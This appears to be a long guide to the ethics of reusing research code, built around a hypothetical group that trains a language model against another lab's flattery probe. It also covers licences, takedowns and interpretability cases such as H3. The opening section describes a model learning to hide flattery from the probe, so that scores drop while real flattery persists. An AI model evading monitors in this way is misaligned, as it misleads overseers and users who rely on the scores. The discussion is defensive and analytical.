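Suppose B plans to train a language model against A's probe and release it to the public as an unusually frank adviser. A's email contains results from an unpublished trial in which A trained a small model the same way. The share of answers the probe marked as flattering fell from 40% to 5%, but people who read the answers thought the flattering share had fallen only from 40% to 35%. The training had mostly taught the model to flatter in ways the probe missed.

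B can check this by repeating the trial on its own model, with readers who don't know which version wrote each answer. Suppose B gets a similar result, so A's reason is true. The harm could be serious, because people might ask the adviser about their savings or health and trust it more than they should. B also couldn't take the weights back after release.

Flattering models are already common, but the release would add to the harm because B would be offering a low probe score as evidence of its model's frankness. Rebuilding the probe from A's paper would make no difference, since a model could learn to evade the new probe too. B could instead train the model on readers' ratings of flattery and use the probe only to check the results. Before releasing anything, B should consult the developer of the model it is training, some of the people likely to use the adviser, and a researcher from neither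 group.

B should therefore not go ahead with the release as planned, but it can still run the experiment. If B keeps the trained model on its own computers and relies on human readers to measure flattery, nobody will take bad advice from the model, and the results will help other researchers judge how far they can trust a probe. A's README also discourages this training, but A's reason for discouraging it gives B no cause to stop.

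Now suppose B plans only the internal experiment, and A's email gives a different reason. One of A's doctoral students is preparing the same study, and B, which has far more computing power, will probably publish first. B has no reason to doubt this. The student could lose some recognition, which matters early in a career, but could still publish a second study that confirms or challenges B's. Other groups could also publish before the student, and B wouldn't help the student by writing its own probe, since the student is worried about who publishes first.

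In this case B may go ahead and doesn't owe A a delay. It would be considerate to ask what the student wants, since their supervisor may not have asked. The student might prefer to work with B or to publish both studies at the same time. If A then adds that the training is dangerous, B should ask for evidence, as it would have if A had raised the danger first, because the warning could be true even though A also wants to protect a student.

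## Telling the author, and stating the objection in the paper

Suppose B decides to run the experiment and keep the trained model on its own computers. The MIT licence doesn't require B to tell A, but sending a message takes little effort, and A may know something that would improve the design. B must also decide what to tell the readers of its paper, who can't see A's email and may assume that A approves.

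### Writing to the author

A reuser should write to the author when the plan is definite enough to describe but still easy to change, which for B means before the main training run. B should write again when it has a draft of the paper, so that A can point out mistakes. Someone who uses a library as its author intended needn't write at all. The case for writing is stronger when the README discourages the use, the author has already objected, or strangers could misuse what the reuser plans to release.

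The message should go to the paper's corresponding author and to whoever maintains the repository. It should give:

- the purpose, including the part that the author is likely to dislike
- the version of the code, with its commit identifier
- any changes to the code
- the release plan, covering the paper, code, model weights and any product
- a date for reply, and what the reuser will do after it

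A friendly reply to a vague message about "building on your work" may not mean that the author accepts the specific plan. The release plan often matters more than the experiment, since an author may accept a private test and object only to a public model. Two or three weeks is usually long enough for a reply, unless it would be due during a holiday or just before a conference deadline.

B should also be clear about whether it wants permission or advice. It already has permission under the MIT licence. If it asks "may we do this?" and goes ahead after A says no, A will reasonably feel misled. It would be more honest to ask whether A knows of any reason why the experiment would fail or harm someone.

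If A replies with an objection, B should say what it will and won't change, and ask whether the paper may describe the email. A may have written more bluntly in private than it would in public, and may want to publish its own trial first. B should let A check and correct the paper's summary of A's objection, but A gets no say over B's results.

### When the author doesn't answer

If the date passes without a reply, B should send one reminder, preferably to a second author as well, and then go ahead as planned. B can't treat silence as approval, because the student who wrote the library may have left the university or the message may have gone to spam. B's paper therefore shouldn't claim that A "raised no objection". If the attempt is worth mentioning, B can give the date of its message and say that it received no answer.

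Going ahead without a reply from the author is less acceptable in two situations. If the code has no licence, the reuser still lacks permission to build on it. If the use could do serious harm, the reuser still needs an informed opinion and should ask another specialist in the method.

### When to delay contact

Telling the author in advance can spoil a critical replication, a study that checks whether a published result holds up. The author might change the repository, announce a correction first or put pressure on the replicators' employer. The replicators can protect themselves by saving a dated copy of the code and registering their analysis plan before they contact the author. Contact is then useful because a replication can fail because of a setting that the paper never mentioned. In most cases, the replicators should also show the author their findings before publication.

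Fear of retaliation is another good reason to delay telling the author. A doctoral student may depend on the author for a reference or a job, and some authors threaten to sue. The student could ask a senior colleague to write, tell the editor in confidence, or contact the author only once the paper is out. But the student should have a specific reason for the fear, because otherwise anyone with an unwelcome plan could use the same excuse.

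The code's author may also be assigned to review the paper. The NeurIPS (2026) main track handbook lets submitting authors declare a personal conflict that would seriously compromise the fairness of the review, and show it only to the program chairs. If the chairs doubt the claim, they may ask a committee to make confidential inquiries. B could use this procedure if A had threatened B, but not merely because A disagreed, since A may be the reviewer best able to find B's mistakes.

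### How far the security comparison goes

Computer security researchers report flaws through an established procedure called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details later, often after a fixed period. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws, normally allows 90 days. During that time the maker can fix the flaw, and the deadline discourages it from leaving users exposed indefinitely. NeurIPS tells authors whose papers expose a vulnerability to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures.

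B can borrow the private notice, the precise description and the fixed date. The rest of the comparison mostly doesn't apply, because A can't make B's training safe by correcting its library. Any harm would come from B's own plans, so B, the group sending the notice, is the one that can prevent it.

A deadline in security research is also meant to protect the public, since attackers may already be exploiting a flaw while its maker delays. Once the deadline passes, the researcher can argue that publishing will help users protect themselves. B can't make that argument for releasing a model that A warned about, because nobody is exposed to the model while B waits for A, and the deadline only protects B's schedule.

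The comparison works better when someone relies on the method. If a company used A's probe to screen its chatbot's answers and B found a low-compute way to train a model to evade it, the company could change its checks before B published the details. In that case, B should warn the company and agree on a publication date with it. B should also report ordinary security bugs in the library to A, who can fix them.

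### What conferences require

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which set their own rules about reused code. NeurIPS authors complete a checklist that appears at the end of the paper. *To Align or Not To Align* (Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić, 2026), a study of how to combine trained models, includes the current version of the checklist. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, relies on an impact statement and the categories in its *Research Ethics*. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences cover language technology, uses ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*.

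| Subject | NeurIPS | ICML | ACL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit and licence | Credit the creators, state the licence and respect the terms of use | Reviewers can flag problems with copyright or terms of use | Cite the creators and discuss the licence or terms |
| Author's intended use | No question about existing code | No question in the call for papers or ethics policy | Discuss whether the use fits, if the creator specified one |
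| Risks | Discuss harms, and describe safeguards for releasing high-risk data or models | Impact statement, though a stock sentence will often do | Discuss potential risks, including misuse |
| Published with accepted papers | Checklist, reviews and discussion | Original submission, reviews and discussion | Checklist |

None of these rules requires authors to disclose that the original author objected. The closest is ACL's question B3, which covers whether the use of existing code, data or models was "consistent with their intended use, provided that it was specified". A specified an intended use in the README, so B would have to discuss whether the reuse was consistent with it. If A had objected only by email, B could arguably leave the objection out.

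The question is whether B discussed the fit, so B can truthfully answer yes and explain that its use departed from A's request. Even a justified "No" isn't grounds for rejection, according to ACL Rolling Review, so B has little to lose by being honest. Misleading answers can lead to rejection without review. A can check B's answer if the paper is accepted, because ACL Rolling Review made the responses public for accepted papers at EMNLP, one of ACL's main conferences, and at later ACL conferences (*EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*).

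Reviewers may not have time to compare an answer with a README. ACL Rolling Review received 17,087 submissions in May 2026 and had 10,636 reviewers. The submission cap announced in its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) may help, but it doesn't change what authors must disclose about reused code.

At NeurIPS, B could truthfully answer that it had respected the library's licence and terms of use, since A's request isn't a term. The safeguards question probably wouldn't apply. Gröger and colleagues marked it as not applicable because they were releasing only code, and the question covers data and models. However, under the guidance on new assets, authors should discuss "whether and how consent was obtained from people whose asset is used". NeurIPS was probably thinking mainly of people's data, but the wording is broad enough to cover code. If B released a modified version of the library,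 it could cite the MIT licence as consent, but for a complete answer it would also need to mention A's objection.

NeurIPS expects authors to communicate the "known or anticipated consequences" of their research, and its checklist mentions harms from systems that work as intended but give incorrect results. A model that scores well on the probe while still flattering its users fits that description. B would therefore have to report the danger A warned about, but not that the warning came from A.

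In 2026 ICML began publishing the original submission of every accepted paper, with the reviews and the authors' replies. If B mentioned the objection only in the final version, readers could see that the reviewers hadn't known about it. ICML requires position papers, which argue for a point of view, to describe opposing views, but that rule wouldn't cover B's paper, which would report an experiment. ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference, tells researchers to report circumstances that might create even a perceived conflict of interest. A bitter dispute with A might qualify, although the rule's only example is funding.

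#### Disclosing the objection anonymously

All three venues hide authors' names from reviewers. B can still write that "the library's authors objected by email", because this doesn't identify B to most readers. If the argument was on a public web page under B's name, B should leave out the link until the conference accepts the paper.

ICML tells authors to remove names and licences from the code they submit. B should remove its own name but keep A's MIT notice. The licence requires copies to include that notice, which names A's university. ICML publishes the supplementary material of accepted papers, so if B deleted the notice and the paper were accepted, a copy without it would become public. If B thinks the instruction covers A's notice too, it should ask the program chairs.

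### Credit that looks like approval

Crediting A can create the false impression that A supports the project. BSD 3-clause bans using authors' names for promotion, but a company can still keep the copyright notice and state in its documentation which library it used. Putting "powered by Group A's flattery probe" at the top of a sales page would be a serious risk.

CC BY has a similar ban, but it also gives the licensor some control over the credit. Under the Creative Commons licence text, the licensor can ask for a reasonable form of credit, such as a group's name instead of its members' names, or ask for the credit to be removed. The user must then remove it as far as is reasonably practicable, even from an unmodified copy, according to Martech Zone's *CC BY*, a guide for marketers. For example, B could take a name off its website, but not out of copies that other people had downloaded.

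A's library is under the MIT licence, which includes no right to have credit removed. If B distributes the code, it must keep the copyright notice even if A's researchers are embarrassed by the connection, unless the university agrees to a change. CC BY does include that right, so if A had published its paper under CC BY and B reproduced a diagram from it, A could ask B to remove the credit from the diagram.

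A couldn't use the licence to have its paper removed from B's list of references. Nobody needs copyright permission to name a paper or discuss its ideas, and Creative Commons states that its licences don't regulate uses that need no permission. Scholarly rules govern citation, and NeurIPS requires authors to cite any paper that influenced their submission. If B didn't cite A, readers might think B invented the probe.

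The two rules could conflict over the diagram, since B would have to tell readers its source even if A wanted that credit removed. The easiest solution is for B to draw its own diagram and cite A's paper in the text as the source of the method.

Acknowledgements need more care than citations, because people generally read thanks as a sign of help or goodwill. B should thank A only for something A did, such as checking a summary, and should ask A first.

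### A model statement

The table gives a statement for B's paper, assuming that B's own experiment confirmed A's warning. The poor version beside it is what a nervous group might write.

| Part | Model statement | Poor statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | "We used version 1.2 of Group A's probe library under the MIT licence. We changed one file so that our training code could read the probe's scores." | "We used an open-source probe library." |
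| Request | "In the README, Group A asks people not to use the library as a training signal." | (Nothing) |
| Objection | "Group A also objected by email before we began. It warned that a model could learn to hide flattery from the probe, and sent us results from an unpublished trial. We mention these with its permission." | "Some researchers have concerns about this type of training." |
| Reason for going ahead | "We ran the experiment to test this warning. Readers who didn't know which model had written each answer also rated the answers for flattery. Their ratings support Group A's warning." | "We consider these concerns speculative, and the licence permits our use." |
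| Release | "We will not release the trained model." | "We have taken appropriate precautions." |
| Group A's role | "Group A checked our summary of its objection. It took no part in the study and does not endorse it." | "We thank Group A for its support." |

With the version number and the description of the change, other researchers can repeat the work, and A can tell whether a fault it has since fixed affected the result. The poor statement doesn't even name the library.

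Mentioning the README shows that B knew about the request. A reader who saw only the poor statement and later found the request would wonder what else B had left out.

"Some researchers have concerns" is true but misleading. It leaves out that the people who built the probe objected while B could still change its plans, and that they sent evidence. Given that evidence, it would also be unfair to call their objection "speculative". B may disagree with A's interpretation, but if A allows it to describe the results, it should say what the trial found and why it isn't convinced.

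The poor statement relies on the licence, which settles a legal question A never raised. A's warning was about what the model would learn, and the good statement addresses that by reporting a test and its result. If readers had found the new model much less likely to flatter, B could have said so just as plainly.

Readers cannot tell what the "appropriate precautions" were, let alone whether they were adequate. A decision to withhold the trained model is easy to understand, and readers will know if B later releases it anyway. The last line of the poor statement is false, because A did not support the study. It also relies on A's reputation to reassure readers about a use that A opposed.

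The statement belongs where the paper first describes the library, usually in the methods section. B should put a shorter version in the README of any code it releases, because many people will find the code without reading the paper. B doesn't need to publish the emails, but should keep them in case an editor asks about the dispute.

If A doesn't want B to mention the email, B should leave out the email and the unpublished trial. B can still quote the public README and explain in its own words that a model might learn to evade the probe. B also needn't report every complaint. Readers learn nothing about the risks or results from hearing that A's student hoped to publish first, and the disclosure could embarrass the student.

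### How the original author can reply

A can reply most easily by adding a notice to its own README. A should give the date, the request, the reason and any evidence, and can add that it took no part in B's study. The notice doesn't bind anyone who uses the library under the MIT licence, but it reaches future users and gives ACL authors an intended use to discuss. A shouldn't accuse B of breaking the licence, because B didn't. A also can't fairly criticise earlier users for ignoring a notice it added later.

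A can reply to B's findings with a public comment on the paper or an article of its own. The most useful reply would be to publish A's trial in enough detail for others to repeat it. Readers could then compare the two experiments instead of choosing between the two groups' accounts of their disagreement.

If B misdescribes A's objection, implies that A approved or fails to credit the library, A should write to the journal's editor, or to the program chairs for a conference paper, and request a specific correction. The letter should quote the problematic sentence, explain what is wrong with it and suggest new wording. An editor can act on that much more easily than on a general complaint that B behaved badly.

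A formal ethics complaint needs a stronger basis. NeurIPS accepts reports of violations of its Code of Ethics, can investigate even after publication, and may revoke a paper's published status. The Code of Ethics doesn't forbid authors to use software against its creator's wishes. A would have a better case if B had received the trial results and then told readers that it knew of no risks. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* asks reviewers to describe a problem in terms of ACL's code of ethics, and A would do well to frame a complaint the same way.

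If A first sees B's paper as a reviewer for NeurIPS, A can't respond to it publicly during the review, because NeurIPS forbids reviewers to share a submission or discuss it with outsiders. A should tell the area chair, who oversees the paper's reviews, about the dispute and let the chair decide whether A should continue reviewing.

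## What happens when the author removes the code

Group A might decide that replying to B's paper isn't enough, and delete the repository. B would keep its copy and its rights under the MIT licence. But the link in B's paper would be dead, new users would have to find the code elsewhere, and nobody would fix later bugs. How much reuse a removal prevents depends mostly on who already has a copy and whether they share it.

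### Microsoft withdraws VibeVoice

Microsoft released VibeVoice, which turns a written script into speech, under the MIT licence on 25 August 2025. It can produce up to 90 minutes of conversation with as many as four speakers, according to the project's repository (Microsoft, *VibeVoice*, 2025). The weights came in two sizes, 1.5B and 7B (also called Large).

On 4 September Microsoft deleted the GitHub repository and the larger model on Hugging Face. A developer who had saved the code about two days earlier published a backup. The developer had also copied the models. The backup's note on PyPI (2025), an index from which programmers install Python packages, records the deletion.

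The repository came back the next day without its code. Microsoft said it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but gave no examples. In an early version of the statement, which survives in a fork, Microsoft (2025) described the repository as disabled "until we are confident", so it probably hoped to restore the code. In the current version, it says only that it removed the code. A hospital team building voices for patients who can't speak could not have told from either version whether Microsoft was worried about projects like theirs.

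Microsoft has since released related models that are harder to use for impersonation. In December 2025 it released a small real-time speech model with ready-made voices in an embedded format, chosen partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes. Users must contact the team for a different voice. In January 2026 Microsoft added a model that transcribes speech. It had not restored the original speech-generation code by May 2026, although ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, had accepted the paper about it for an oral presentation.

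The withdrawal was also incomplete. Microsoft's *VibeVoice*, the company's own collection on Hugging Face, still offered the 1.5B weights in July 2026 and listed about 35,100 downloads for them. Someone could take those weights from Microsoft and the code from the backup. The larger weights survived as well. Hugging Face's *VibeVoice*, a copy of another user's re-upload, was one page that still offered them in August 2026. It showed only three downloads in a month, so it is poor evidence that many people use them.

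#### The model card and the licence

Microsoft had tried to discourage some uses in the model card, the page that describes the model. A Hugging Face user, Jinstudio, in *VibeVoice*, reposted the smaller model with Microsoft's card. The card limits the model to research and lists five uses for which the release is "not intended or licensed". Three of them involve deception:

- cloning a real person's voice without explicit, recorded consent
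- presenting generated audio as a genuine recording
- converting a voice live during a phone or video call

The other two items on the list are things the model does badly: languages other than English and Chinese, and music or background sound. The list therefore rules out a student generating French as well as a fraudster, which makes it harder to take seriously as a set of prohibitions.

The MIT licence has no such list, so VibeVoice raises the same doubt as a README that adds "for research use only" to an unaltered MIT file. The words "or licensed" support the stricter reading, but Microsoft complained in its statement about departures from its intent and didn't allege a breach of the licence.

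The card also describes technical safeguards, including a spoken disclaimer in every audio file and an inaudible watermark. Someone with the source code can delete the step that adds the disclaimer, so these safeguards are less effective against people who intend to deceive.

#### WizardLM 2

Microsoft's deletion of WizardLM 2 in April 2024 differed because the problem Gagnon and colleagues describe was a missing toxicity test, not misuse. Anyone with a copy could run such a test before using the model. Someone with a copy of VibeVoice has no equivalent remedy, because the convincing speech it is designed to produce is also what makes it dangerous.

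### What a host will do on request

Authors can delete their own GitHub repositories whenever they like. To remove someone else's copy, they usually have to send a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law that protects hosts from liability for their users' copyright infringements if the hosts follow a set procedure. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* describes the main steps:

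1. The copyright owner checks that the copy is unauthorised and sends a notice that identifies both the original and the copy.
2. GitHub publishes the notice without personal details and forwards it to the user.
3. If the complaint covers only part of a repository, the user gets about one business day to change it. If it covers everything, GitHub disables the repository promptly.
4. A user who thinks the owner has made a mistake can send a counter notice.
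5. GitHub restores the content after 10 to 14 days unless the owner shows that they have filed a lawsuit.

#### Why a notice fails against a licensed copy

GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* requires the sender to state a good-faith belief that neither the copyright owner nor the law authorises the use. An owner who released code under the MIT licence authorised everyone to copy it, so they can't honestly make that statement about a copy that keeps the required notice. The sender must also swear, under penalty of perjury, that they own the copyright or act for the owner. A's researchers couldn't swear to that without their university. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents a copy as infringing may have to pay damages.

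A groundless takedown notice can still take a copy offline for a couple of weeks, because GitHub checks only whether the notice meets the legal requirements and leaves the two sides to settle whether the claim is valid. The reuser can respond with a counter notice, which GitHub says can correct mistakes such as an overlooked licence. Under GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the reuser must identify the disabled content and give a name, telephone number and physical address. GitHub leaves the contact details out of the public version but may send the full notice to the other side. A student who is afraid of the author should therefore talk to the university's lawyers before sending a counter notice.

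A takedown notice is much more likely to succeed against a copy that breaks the licence. If a reuser has deleted the MIT licence notice, the owner can complain but must explain how to fix the problem, which may only mean restoring the attribution. If the code never had a licence, the owner can demand that the copy be removed, unless an exception such as fair use applies.

#### Forks and the host's own rules

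When an author deletes a public GitHub repository, its public forks remain. GitHub's *Forks* explains that an active fork becomes the new upstream repository, at the head of the remaining copies. If the author makes the repository private instead, the public forks stay public in a separate network. Deleting a private repository also deletes its forks, but not the copies people have on their own computers.

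A copyright takedown notice to GitHub doesn't automatically cover a repository's forks. The copyright owner has to list each fork and confirm that they have investigated it. In a network of more than 100 repositories, GitHub may disable all of them if the owner swears that, judging by a representative number of forks, most or all infringe.

Hosts also have their own rules, which apply whatever the licence permits. GitHub has separate procedures for trademark complaints and for private data such as passwords, and its acceptable-use policy forbids software that generates unauthorised product keys. An author who invokes one of these rules has to show how the copy breaks it. Having written the code gives them no extra authority, and simply disliking how somebody uses it is unlikely to be enough.

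#### Archives

Software Heritage collects public source code from GitHub, PyPI and many other sites so that it survives when those sites or their users delete it. Software Heritage confirms in its FAQ that it keeps code after the author deletes the repository. Inria, a French research institute, is responsible for the archive, so French law applies, and it has no counter-notice procedure. Under Software Heritage's *Content policy*, a person who wants something removed must give detailed proof of identity, the exact location of the content, the relevant law and their correspondence with whoever published it. An author who regrets releasing code under an open licence would struggle to give legal grounds for removing it.

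If the archive removes something, mirrors run by other institutions don't automatically remove it too. Software Heritage's *Takedown notices on mirrors* leaves that decision to each mirror's operator, because operators work under different laws. It cites GitHub's deletion of youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, as an example of a removal Software Heritage wouldn't have made.

Zenodo, where many researchers deposit data and code, gives authors more control. OpenAIRE's *Zenodo introduces a new way to manage and correct published records* explains that they can delete a record themselves within 30 days of publication, and after that must send a short justification for Zenodo's staff to review. Either way, a "tombstone" page stays at the old address so that links in citations still work. DataCite's *Best Practices for Tombstone Pages* recommends including the full citation and the reason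 the item is unavailable. An author who removes code from a GitHub repository could similarly leave a README with the date and the reason.

### How well copies survive

The best evidence on whether code stays available after removal comes from malware. Developers who write in the programming language Go usually download packages, called modules, through a proxy run by Google. The proxy keeps a copy of each version so that programs can still be built with the same modules later. Bae and Yagemann (2026), in *Beyond Takedown*, studied attackers who copied legitimate modules and added code that downloads malware. They searched GitHub by hand, then scanned modules listed in the proxy's index and found 2,289 malicious versions among them.

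Their most convincing test used 390 modules found in both searches. By June 2025, 74 of these had disappeared from GitHub, but the proxy still served all of them in July.

Their larger figure is less convincing. In August, Bae and Yagemann could no longer find 1,586 of the 2,289 modules on GitHub, and they had downloaded at least 1,577 of those, or 99.4%, from the proxy. But they downloaded them in July, when some of the repositories may still have been on GitHub, and they didn't query the proxy again after August. The figure shows how many modules had reached the proxy, but not what share remained there after being removed from GitHub.

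Two further details limit what a researcher can conclude about ordinary code. Deletion may work much better for code that nobody has fetched through a proxy, and 1,723 of the 2,113 malicious repositories found by hand weren't in the proxy set. The proxy's copies also weren't permanent. After Bae and Yagemann reported the malware, Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 versions and GitHub removed 684 repositories. Both companies had an obvious reason to act against malware, but they wouldn't have the same reason to act against a harmless library whose author had changed their mind.

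Churilov, a researcher working alone, had much more trouble withdrawing a list he had never meant to publish. Language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register a package under one of the invented names and wait for people to install it. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, compiled a list of names that five models all invented. He sent it privately to security staff at PyPI and at the company Socket on 29 April 2026. The next day he added it to his public repository by mistake, and a copy went into an open Zenodo record.

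He noticed on 23 July. Three days later, somebody forked the repository. In August he deleted the folder from the current version, but Git kept it in the history, where anyone could find it. On 7 November he finally rewrote the history, restricted the Zenodo files and asked GitHub to remove its cached copies, but the fork still contains the list.

The exposure had no effect that Churilov could detect. Within about six months, people had registered 1 of the 104 names that all five models invented (1.0%) and 24 of 2,178 names that he had never published (1.1%). When he compared names of similar length and frequency, the numbers were 0 of 87 and 2 of 101. The samples were small, so the study could have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. The Zenodo copy had only 20 downloads. A copy can stay online for months without attracting many people who would misuse it,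 so a late removal may still be useful.

Popular material spreads further. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that once a language model had been altered to remove its safety training, people repackaged it an average of 2.4 times.

### Removals that had other effects

#### Chef Sugar

Seth Vargo wrote Chef Sugar, a small library that made it easier to write scripts for Chef, a program that companies use to configure their servers. In September 2019 he learned that the company behind Chef had a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). He deleted the library from GitHub and from RubyGems, the index people installed it from. Some Chef customers' systems stopped working because their scripts downloaded Chef Sugar each time they ran.

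Chef republished the code from a copy, which the library's open licence allowed, so the technical disruption was short. Its chief executive at first defended the contract, but within days he announced that the company wouldn't renew its contracts with ICE or Customs and Border Protection when they expired. Chef's employees had also objected, and the deletion had drawn a lot of publicity, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to the missing library.

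Vargo's removal of his code put pressure on Chef because Chef's customers depended on a live download. A company that kept its own copy would have felt no pressure. The removal also inconvenienced customers who had no connection with immigration enforcement, and an author considering the same protest should take that into account. Vargo could have spared those customers by publishing his objection and refusing further maintenance, though this would probably have attracted less attention.

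#### Treefinder

Gangolf Jobb let scientists use Treefinder, his program for building evolutionary trees, free of charge but under his own licence. In 2015 he changed the licence to exclude users in the United States, and later users in eight European countries, because he objected to American policy and European immigration policy.

That November *BMC Evolutionary Biology* retracted the 2004 paper that had introduced the program, though it found no fault with the science. The journal required authors to make such software available to any scientist who wanted to use it, a policy which Jobb's new terms violated. His two co-authors had no control over the licence and supported the retraction.

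The retraction penalised Jobb but didn't help a biologist in Germany who needed the program. If an author deletes a repository of openly licensed code, a better option is for the editor to attach a note to the paper with a link to an archived copy, so that readers keep both the paper and the software. Retraction makes more sense when the author has withdrawn both the download and permission to use the code, and no lawful copy is left.

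### What to do with a copy

When work begins, a reuser should save the whole repository, including its history and licence file, and record the commit identifier in case the author later removes the code. If Software Heritage doesn't have the current version, anyone can ask it to archive that version through its Save Code Now page, but only while the repository is still online.

When an author removes the code, the reuser should find out why, because some reasons also affect the reuser's own copy. The author may have left a statement. If not, a short email to ask is enough.

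| Reason for the removal | What a reuser should do with their copy |
| --- | --- |
| Security flaw | Correct the flaw before running the code on anything important, and don't repost the faulty version without a warning |
| Private data in the repository | Delete the data, including from the Git history, and ask whether results based on it can stand |
| The author had no right to license the code | Stop distributing it and contact the real owner |
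| Error in the method | Check which results depend on the error and correct them |
| Misuse by other people | Keep using it for a harmless purpose, but think hard before offering a new download |
| Protest or embarrassment | Continue under the licence, with accurate credit |

An open licence usually lets the reuser repost the code, but someone who only needs to run it doesn't have to repost it. The case for reposting is strong when other researchers depend on the library and the author has lost interest. It is weaker when the author removed the code because of serious misuse. The reuser should then ask, as with any other reuse, whether another copy would add to the harm. A new download may help potential misusers who would have given up after following a dead link. The reuser could instead give copies only to researchers who ask for them.

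Anyone who reposts the code should keep the licence notice, say that the copy is unofficial and edit statements that are no longer true. Both reposted VibeVoice model cards, for example, still include Microsoft's request to report problems to its team and its promise to update "this repository", although Microsoft doesn't control either page. A reader could easily think that Microsoft still maintains the model.

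A study can be reproducible without the reuser reposting the code. If an archive has the code, the reuser can cite that version by its permanent identifier and describe the settings in full. If no archive has it and reposting would be unwise, the reuser can keep a private copy, publish its cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files) and let the editor or other researchers inspect the copy on request.

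### If Group A deletes the probe library

Suppose A deletes its repository two weeks before B submits its paper. B can still finish the paper because it has version 1.2 with the MIT licence, along with a record of the commit and the emails in which A objected. If B has reposted the library with the licence notice intact, a takedown notice would fail.

B asks A why the library was removed. A replies that a start-up has begun training a commercial adviser against the probe and advertises the low scores as proof of honesty. B's experiment doesn't contribute to this, and its findings may help customers see why the scores are worthless, so B has no reason to withdraw the paper. But if B posted a new copy of the library on its own page, another start-up could easily find it and do the same.

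B finds version 1.2 in Software Heritage. It cites that copy in the paper and publishes only the file it changed, with A's notice attached. Other researchers can then rebuild the experiment. After checking the wording with A, B also revises its statement about the library to say when and why A removed it.

A might instead answer that the labelled answers in the repository included real users' messages, which A had published without their consent. The MIT licence doesn't give B those users' permission. B should delete the messages from every copy it controls, ask its own ethics board whether it can keep the results, and if necessary train a new probe on answers from people who agreed to take part. B also shouldn't direct readers to the copy archived by Software Heritage, and should tell A about that copy so that A can ask for its removal.

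## Interpretability and alignment methods used against their purpose

Group B's plan to train a model against A's probe is hypothetical, but people have used real interpretability and alignment research in ways that worry researchers in both fields. Critics sometimes describe all of these uses as misuse against the authors' wishes, usually without evidence of what the authors wanted. An author who has said nothing about a use may approve of it or may not know about it. The cases below start with one with no reported objection and end with one that prominent researchers have publicly warned against.

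### Induction heads and the H3 architecture

Many interpretability researchers hope that understanding models will make them safer. The same understanding can help engineers build more capable models. Some alignment researchers see this as a drawback because it leaves less time to solve safety problems. One example they argue about is H3, a language-model design from December 2022.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a transformer, the design behind most chatbots, components called attention heads compare the current token with earlier ones and copy information from the best matches. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Boyle's law" and reaches "Boyle's" again, the head finds the first "Boyle's" and makes "law" more likely as the next word. Researchers at Anthropic argued in 2022 that this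 ability accounts for most of what a transformer can learn from its prompt alone.

Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation that attention requires. A state space model avoids this by keeping a running summary of the text, called the state. At each token it computes x_i = A·x_(i−1) + B·u_i and then y_i = C·x_i + D·u_i, where u is the input, x the state, y the output, and A to D are matrices learned in training. Such models needed less computation for long texts but were noticeably worse at language.

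To find out why, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) tested small models on two puzzles. In the induction-head task, a special marker appears in a sequence of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model must name the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and must answer 2 when "a" appears again. The last column of the table gives the perplexity of larger models on web text, from a separate test. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the text, so lower is better.

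| Design | Induction-head task (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity on web text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | |
| S4D (state space) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older state space models could not remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens across the sequence. They designed H3 to do both. In its simplest form, an H3 layer computes Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V), where Q, K and V are signals computed from the input, ⊙ multiplies element by element, and SSM_shift and SSM_diag are small state space models.

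Suppose the text contains the pair "a 3". When the layer reaches 3, the shift model still holds the previous token. Because that token is "a", the first multiplication passes the 3 to the diagonal model, which stores it for the rest of the sequence. When "a" appears again, multiplying by Q outputs the 3.

A hybrid of H3 and two attention layers reached a perplexity of 19.6, better than the transformer's. Fu and colleagues then trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters, which matched or beat transformers of the same size on most tasks in SuperGLUE, a set of language tests.

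#### How much the interpretability research mattered

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) writes that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, including H3. He means this as praise, in answer to sceptics who think interpretability never improves anything. People who worry about faster AI progress cite the same example as a warning. Other alignment researchers reply that such papers have contributed little to the leading models and that hand-designed structure seldom keeps its advantage once developers use much more computing power.

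The H3 paper supports a position between these two. The induction-head task exposed the weakness that H3 was built to correct, and without attention layers H3 beat Gated State Spaces by three points of perplexity. But Fu and colleagues also say that their design was loosely inspired by linear attention, an earlier form of attention that needs less computation, and they took H3's multiplication steps from it. The hybrid's success also owes less to induction heads than it first appears. Gated State Spaces had almost completely failed the induction-head task, yet with two attention layers it reached a perplexity of 19.8, close to the H3 hybrid's 19.6. The attention layers apparently made up for most of what the older design lacked.

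The test may have stayed in use longer than the architecture. *Mamba* (2023), a later state space design that Tri Dao of the H3 team helped to develop, used induction heads as one of its tests. H3, one of the models compared, had stopped improving after 81,920 training steps. *Geometric SSM* (2025) still used the task and added a harder version in which several tokens together act as the marker. Interpretability research therefore gave designers an easy way to find out what a new architecture can't do, which could matter more than the research's influence on any one model.

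Neither Fu and colleagues nor Potts mentions any objection from the researchers who discovered induction heads. Those researchers published a finding and others built on it, as Merton's norm would lead them to expect.

### Alignment methods and censorship

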